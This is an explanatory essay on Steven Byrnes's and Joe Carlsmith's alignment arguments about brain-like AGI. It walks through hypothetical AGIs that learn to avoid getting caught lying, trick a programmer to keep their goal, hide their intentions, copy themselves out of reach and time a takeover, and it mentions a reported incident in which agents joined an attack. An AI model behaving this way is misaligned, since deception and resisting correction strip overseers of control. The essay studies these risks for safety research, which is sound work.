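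The likelihood of the first half of the dilemma depends on what RL makes agents want. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep RL agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Rewarding an agent for putting trash away strengthens whatever routines lead it to recognize and pursue trash, and none of these has to be about reward. Byrnes accepts much of this argument. He thinks an AGI could know that hacking its reward would produce a huge score and still not care, much as someone can read about cocaine without craving it. A perfectly accurate value function would have to be right even about plans the AGI has never tried, and no finite amount of training guarantees that. So the dilemma describes where learning tends to push an AGI if nothing interferes, and a particular AGI might never get there.

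Byrnes proposes judging each update by whether it brings the value function closer to the designers' intentions. An update that made secretly hacking the Steering Subsystem more attractive would improve the AGI's predictions, and so its inner alignment, but it would be a bad update that designers need to prevent. Likewise, each of the twelve uncaught lies moved the value function closer to the reward function and further from what the supervisor wanted. Byrnes's standard doesn't give designers a method for preventing such updates, because the learning algorithm has access to the rewards but not to the intentions.

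Byrnes concludes that dividing the alignment problem into inner and outer alignment is an excellent starting point, but that the two may not have separate solutions. Interpretability could link the designers' intentions directly to the AGI's goals. For instance, a tool that located the AGI's concept of hacking its own reward might let programmers stop that concept from gaining value.

In the comments on *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says he is somewhat pessimistic about choosing a reward function and training environment in the hope that a grown-up AGI will have one particular goal. He notes that many human adults try to take care of their children, but many don't. He would replace or supplement that approach with one based on interpretability, or else try to build AGIs with "good hearts" and trust their judgment, as people do with the next generation.

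Another commenter would rather align the AGI closely to its reward function and accept what they see as a low risk of wireheading. They think large datasets can capture human values well enough to produce a robust reward function, especially if the AI learns from them before or while it gains its other abilities. They also think an AI that had absorbed good values would have its own reasons to keep them.

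Byrnes's argument about scheming is largely a reply to this kind of plan. He says that an AI that can fool a human observer can also fool a classifier trained on that observer's labels. The commenter's plan also requires the AI both to keep its early values and to follow the reward function, and these aims can conflict. An AI that kept its early values would eventually stop following the reward function wherever the two differed, and would be safe only if those values were good.

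### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from acquiring new desires. Someone who finds out that the capital of Uganda is Kampala has updated their world-model, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it has gained a desire. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but programmers might be able to pause or limit the updates to its desires.

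Over-sculpting means continuing to update the AGI's desires until they fit the reward function too well, including its loopholes. Under-sculpting means stopping before the desires are right. In these terms, specification gaming happens when updates make the desires worse, and goal misgeneralization happens when the desires go wrong for lack of updates.

The simplest way to avoid over-sculpting would be to stop all desire updates after a fixed time. This resembles early stopping, a standard machine learning technique that works when a model learns a simple, real pattern before it learns random noise. Byrnes thinks it would fail here because the intended desire may not be simpler than the unintended one or learned before it. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the AGI to model what another person believes. He expects the AGI to learn the second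 one first, because the other person's annoyance is easy to observe, so its desires would be wrong from the first update.

In the invented example, the outcome depends on that order. Stopping after eleven uncaught lies would have left the AGI averse to lying, but only because it began by treating all lies alike. If it had tied the penalty to the supervisor's annoyance from the start, the value of a safe lie would have begun at 0. A single uncaught lie would then have raised it to +0.2, and stopping at any point after that would not have helped.

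He therefore looks for ways to block some updates and not others. In one plan, which he proposed in 2023, programmers would find a concept such as human flourishing in the AGI's world-model, manually make it a very strong desire, and alter the learning algorithm so that nothing could weaken or outcompete it. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan. An AGI might also protect its own desires from change, which could be good or bad.

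Human compassion may be another example. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega that offers him deals at the expense of aliens he will never meet. He would accept the first, which saves 100,000 people from catching HIV but puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye. The deals get worse each day, and by the tenth day, Omega offers a bubble tea for his spouse if he vaporizes a planet of billions. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He tentatively suggests that the brain learns to detect other people, and updates that detector only when someone is physically present. The detector would still respond to the thought of someone suffering, so harming people who are far away would not teach us to stop caring about them.

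One commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting Omega's offers, and that fear of getting caught explains more of human decency than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not to claim anything about how common they are.

Under-sculpting also has dangers. Byrnes considers path-dependence a minor one, meaning that what an AGI ends up wanting may depend on which desires it happened to pick up first. He is more worried about how it would apply a concept like human flourishing to situations unlike any it has seen. When people judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they keep consulting their innate reactions, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AGI without those reactions would have only a set of associations, some of which might not fit the new case.

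A commenter argued that models like Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, and that people get much of their morality from culture. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this point "kinda wrong" and was still considering it, though he expected future AIs to rely less on imitating people. Another commenter preferred the new terms to inner and outer alignment but thought they implied a safe middle between the two problems, when an AGI could easily have both at once.

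## Instrumental convergence and an AGI that protects or changes its goals

Being able to switch off an AGI and try again would make a slightly wrong goal much less alarming, but Byrnes expects programmers to lose that ability at some point. His reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means to be useful for many different goals. In *The technical alignment problem*, he gives the example of an AGI that wants to cure cancer. It could better achieve that goal by avoiding shutdown, learning more, gaining money and influence, and building other AGIs with the same goal. Goodhart's Law makes the intended goal hard to install, but Byrnes thinks a dangerous one is so easy to install that programmers could do it by accident.

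### The programmer opens her laptop

Suppose the AGI sees its programmer open her laptop and expects her to change its goal. Its Thought Generator proposes letting her do it. The AGI predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, which would make a cure less likely, so the thought gets a negative valence and the AGI drops it. Next it thinks of tricking her into leaving the goal alone. That would let it keep working on a cure and perhaps find one, so this thought gets a positive valence and the AGI starts to act on it. The AGI would use the same process to choose between two drug trials.

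Byrnes warns that human self-preservation can confuse people because it comes in two forms. Someone who wants to live as long as possible because life is wonderful values survival as an end, while someone old, sick and exhausted who refuses to die before finishing a novel values it as a means. The cancer AGI, like the novelist, would value survival as a means. Programmers could presumably also build an AGI that valued its own survival as an end, which Byrnes considers a terrible idea, but they can choose not to. The novelist's kind of self-preservation is harder to prevent because it follows from having a goal and being good at planning, without anyone having to build it in.

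### Which goals lead to it

In *The alignment problem* (2022), Byrnes said instrumental convergence would happen "almost no matter what the AGI's goal is", as long as the AGI could plan flexibly. He cited proofs by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, noting that they covered only certain environments. The main exception he named was the goal "do what the human wants me to do". An AGI with this goal would want to shut down if the human wanted it to. He called this motivation corrigible, a word he now uses broadly for wanting humans to stay informed, in control and able to switch the AI off.

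In the 2026 text, Byrnes drops Turner's proofs and makes a narrower claim. He traces instrumental convergence to what he calls consequentialist preferences, which are preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks, months or more away. The delay matters because money and influence are worth acquiring only if there is time to use them.

The narrower claim also helps show when the 2022 exception would fail. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes described an AI that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer. It might resist shutdown, take her brain apart to find out exactly what she prefers, and then bring that future about. "Do what the human wants" is a safe goal only if it covers what she wants now, including whether she wants the AGI to keep running.

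### A mixture of preferences

One response would be to build AGIs with no consequentialist preferences. Byrnes objects that programmers might try this and fail, since nobody knows how to control an AGI's motivations. He thinks success would be a bigger problem, because the AGI wouldn't accomplish anything important and a less cautious company would soon build one that did.

He also argues that a powerful AGI could care about things other than future states. Humans do, such as how they behave along the way, and human societies still developed language, science and a global economy.

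His 2021 post sketches how an AI with mixed preferences might choose. It was a paperclip maker, but the scheme also fits the cancer AGI. The AGI gives each plan a score $G$ for how well it matches "cancer will get cured" and a score $C$ for how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". It then combines them, for instance as

$$(1-w)\,G + w\,C,$$

where $w$ is the weight on human control. The word "remain" is important. An AGI could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by taking power now and handing it back much later.

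As an invented example, suppose that letting the programmer go ahead scores 0.05 for the cure and 1 for control, while tricking her scores 0.6 and 0. The AGI lets her go ahead if the weight $w$ is above about 0.35. But it might think of a subtler plan, such as spending months persuading her that the change is unnecessary, which scores 0.6 for the cure and 0.8 for control. It rejects that plan only if $w$ is above about 0.73. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which an AI that can't use one route to its goal finds a similar route that its constraints don't quite cover.

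Raising $w$ too far makes the AGI useless. Suppose an ordinary research project scores 0.3 for the cure and 0.95 for control, because any project carries some risk, while doing nothing scores 0 for the cure and 1 for control. If $w$ is above about 0.86, the AGI prefers to do nothing. The safe and useful range for $w$ is then 0.73 to 0.86. If a scheme were subtle enough to score 0.95 for control, no value of $w$ would be both safe and useful.

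Byrnes returned to this balance later in 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, through an argument between an imagined pessimist and optimist. Their AGI wants people to feel good and also takes pride in virtues such as honesty. The pessimist fears that it would gradually shift society's norms towards a future of manufactured bliss without breaking any of them. The optimist answers that the AGI's virtuous side can also look ahead, and would object to where the norms were going. The optimist adds that the drive to make people feel good would override everything else if it were strong enough and do nothing if it were weak enough, so some strength in between should work. The pessimist replies that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes concludes that the mixture could fail in practice but isn't hopeless in principle.

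A commenter on the 2021 post made the more basic criticism that the sketch was too abstract, and told Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as mathematics in a toy environment. They pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on corrigibility harder and more concretely without solving it. The criticism is fair, because the invented numbers assume a sensible score for control, and producing that score is most of the problem. Byrnes himself called it an important, hard and open question how the AI would apply such a concept in strange situations.

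Byrnes doesn't expect a good mixture of preferences to appear by default either. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), he wrote that preferences about the future will be "the main event" in a powerful AI's decisions unless someone designs a mechanism to prevent it.

### The usual agent debugging loop

RL researchers get many good results despite these problems. Byrnes credits this to what he calls the usual agent debugging loop. Researchers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like it, they switch the agent off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners racked up points by spinning in circles while on fire. To fix this, the researchers could add rewards for passing waypoints along the course or remove the objects the agent was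 collecting.

Byrnes thinks having programmers correct an AI is a great approach that will work for a while, but will stop working once the AI can plan well enough in the real world to treat correction as one more thing that could go wrong. He compares this to someone who packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. An AI that expected its programmers to edit it could hide its intentions while it gathered resources and copied itself somewhere they couldn't reach.

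Until then, developers could produce increasingly good demonstrations and growing profits without making any progress on alignment. Byrnes expects the change to be sharp and says that loss of control could happen all at once, since people tend not to launch a coup until they are fairly sure it will succeed. That depends on the AI being patient. An AI that overestimated its chances might alert its programmers by trying too early, as human plotters sometimes do.

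### Carlsmith's case for tolerating alien motives

Byrnes doesn't require an AGI's motivation to be exactly right, as long as the AGI is corrigible. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) develops a more hopeful version of that idea. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligent one would take over and create a world humans would find worthless.

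Carlsmith finds the alien drives plausible and accepts that they would be disastrous in an AI that pushed the long-term future as hard as it could towards its own ideal. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue. Such an AI chooses actions that fit its instructions, without trying to maximise instruction-following over time. It would therefore obey an order to shut down, even though it could then obey no more orders.

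Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue. The AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and its behaviour in other imaginable cases matters much less. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person but can still recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph. An AI might similarly care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in a few odd cases. It may never meet those cases, or it may act strangely in them without seizing power. Carlsmith suspects that small errors in a concept are less dangerous when the AI uses it to filter out bad actions than when the AI tries to maximise it, just as recognising cats takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible.

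This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every imperfection is fatal, but it works less well against Byrnes, who has a specific imperfection in mind. He expects an AGI trained on behaviorist rewards to learn "don't get caught lying" instead of "don't lie". The two rules differ exactly when the AGI could get away with a lie, so its errors would be concentrated on Carlsmith's dangerous inputs. One of Carlsmith's commenters argued similarly that an AI that simply maximised reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape, so nobody should be surprised if it stopped behaving well once it could.

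Carlsmith says he is very worried about scheming, and his plan has a separate step for making sure that the AI isn't faking. He also suggests ways to make the step from safe to dangerous inputs smaller. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly and keep checking a random sample of its work. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would check, the dangerous inputs would look just like the ones it had trained on. This would keep the debugging loop going for longer, at least until the AI learned to guess which tasks it could safely cheat on.

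Some of Carlsmith's optimism comes from how well current AIs follow instructions in new situations. Byrnes attributes that to imitation of human text, which brain-like AGI would lack. Carlsmith also hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, developers could use the vast majority to deal with them. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 makes this hope harder to rely on, because more than half of the agents joined the attack. Carlsmith calls it "extremely scary" to depend on powerful AIs with alien motives, and wants researchers to use AI help to find an alternative before anyone builds superintelligence.

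### When the world-model changes

Even an AGI with the right goal could lose it by learning something. Byrnes calls it an ontological crisis when an agent has to rebuild part of its world-model on a new foundation. For example, a person who wants to get into heaven no longer has a coherent goal after concluding that there is no heaven.

Byrnes's AGI example is the goal "do what I, the human, want you to do", essentially the one he named in 2022 as the exception to instrumental convergence. At first the AGI might think of the human as a single rational agent, which makes the goal clear. Later it learns that she has contradictory goals that change with context, and that her brain is made of neurons. It may still want to do what she wants, but what that refers to is no longer obvious.

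Nobody would know when to expect such a crisis. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, so people have given it more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. As it adapts its old values to its new view of the world, it stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

In 2021, Byrnes suggested that an AI might notice when the associations that make up a concept stopped fitting together, and then either give the plan a lower score or ask a human. That could help with the contradictory human but might not help with the panpsychist, who could find the new worldview coherent.

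### Wanting to want something

An AGI can also think about its own desires, and its value function will score those thoughts like any others. In Byrnes's example, an AGI might assign positive value to "obeying the law" but negative value to "I value obeying the law", which would give it a reason to change itself. It could hack its own code or, even if the code were perfectly secure, choose its thoughts so that credit assignment changed the desire. Designers would want to prevent this, but they would want the AGI to succeed if it didn't value obeying the law and wished that it did.

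Byrnes expects that, by default, what an AGI wants will agree with what it wants to want. The main consequence of wanting to obey the law is obeying the law, so an AGI that likes obeying the law will tend to like wanting to obey it. Humans are a puzzle on this account, because they constantly want things they wish they didn't want.

Byrnes's 2022 explanation for why people can wish they wanted to do something was that they can dislike an activity but like its results. A teenager may find skateboarding practice boring and painful, but want to have practised so that he can win over his high-school crush. He doesn't want to practise, but he wishes he did. Byrnes admitted in a footnote that both feelings should affect both what the teenager wants and what he wants to want. The boredom would also make him want not to want to practise, so the explanation works only if the relative strength of the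 two feelings differs between the two.

In the 2026 text, he says that such conflicts almost always involve pride or shame about how other people see us. The earlier *6 reasons* explains this more fully through Approval Reward, his name for a proposed innate drive that makes it feel good to be liked and admired by people we care about, even when we only imagine their reaction. Wanting something ordinarily matters because it leads us to get it. Byrnes's idea is that the desire itself also matters, because our reward function has access to our thoughts even though our friends don't. Someone can therefore enjoy candy and be ashamed of wanting it, or hate homework and wish they liked it.

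If Byrnes is right about pride and shame, internal conflict in an AGI mostly requires a reward function that responds to thoughts in a particular way, which programmers would have to add deliberately. Under the skateboarding account alone, any planner that cared about both an activity and its results could have such a conflict. Byrnes expects an AGI without this kind of reward function to reflect on its desires and mostly just get better at pursuing them, apart from complications such as ontological crises. Reflection would then be less likely to ruin a good goal or improve a bad one.

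### The handoff

A brain-like AGI's desires keep changing as it receives rewards, and it may want to stop that. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a man leading a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An AGI could also avoid experiences that would change its desires, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. It could even edit the settings of its own learning algorithm, which people can't easily do.

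Byrnes calls an AGI's resistance to changes in its goals a very strong default but not a certainty, because the AGI might have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some changes. Humans show both attitudes. People talk about brainwashing, and radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative in old age. But people also look back on decades of change and think they have become wiser. Byrnes acknowledges that a cynic would say they are rationalising something they couldn't prevent, but he still takes it as proof that smart, ambitious and self-aware agents don't always resist.

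Four months later, in *6 reasons*, Byrnes attributed human openness to change mainly to Approval Reward, because we tend to welcome changes that our friends and idols would admire. A default AGI would have no such drive. So although humans show that a mind can welcome changes to its goals, on Byrnes's account they are a poor guide to whether this AGI would.

This leads to what Byrnes calls a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons to think the AGI is safe. Early in training, its motivations are random, but it is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. Later, it is competent enough to interfere, but with luck it has become corrigible, so it understands and endorses the process that updates its goals. Byrnes deliberately leaves out the option of a process that even a highly intelligent AGI couldn't manipulate. He would love to have one but doesn't think it is realistic.

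The AGI therefore has to become corrigible before it becomes able to resist. If it doesn't, it will probably protect whatever goals it has by then, and its programmers may not notice, because an AGI that hides its intentions can pass the same tests as a corrigible one. Carlsmith's proposal to raise abilities in small steps, while the AGI has no opportunity to go rogue, would give the programmers a better chance of catching an AGI that resisted clumsily.

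If the handoff succeeded, the same tendency to protect goals would start to help. In his 2021 post, Byrnes argued that an AI that wanted humans to remain in control would reject a plan to make itself less corrigible, because the plan would score very poorly against that goal. He noted that the AI could still change itself by accident, and an AGI that never stops learning would have many chances to do so.
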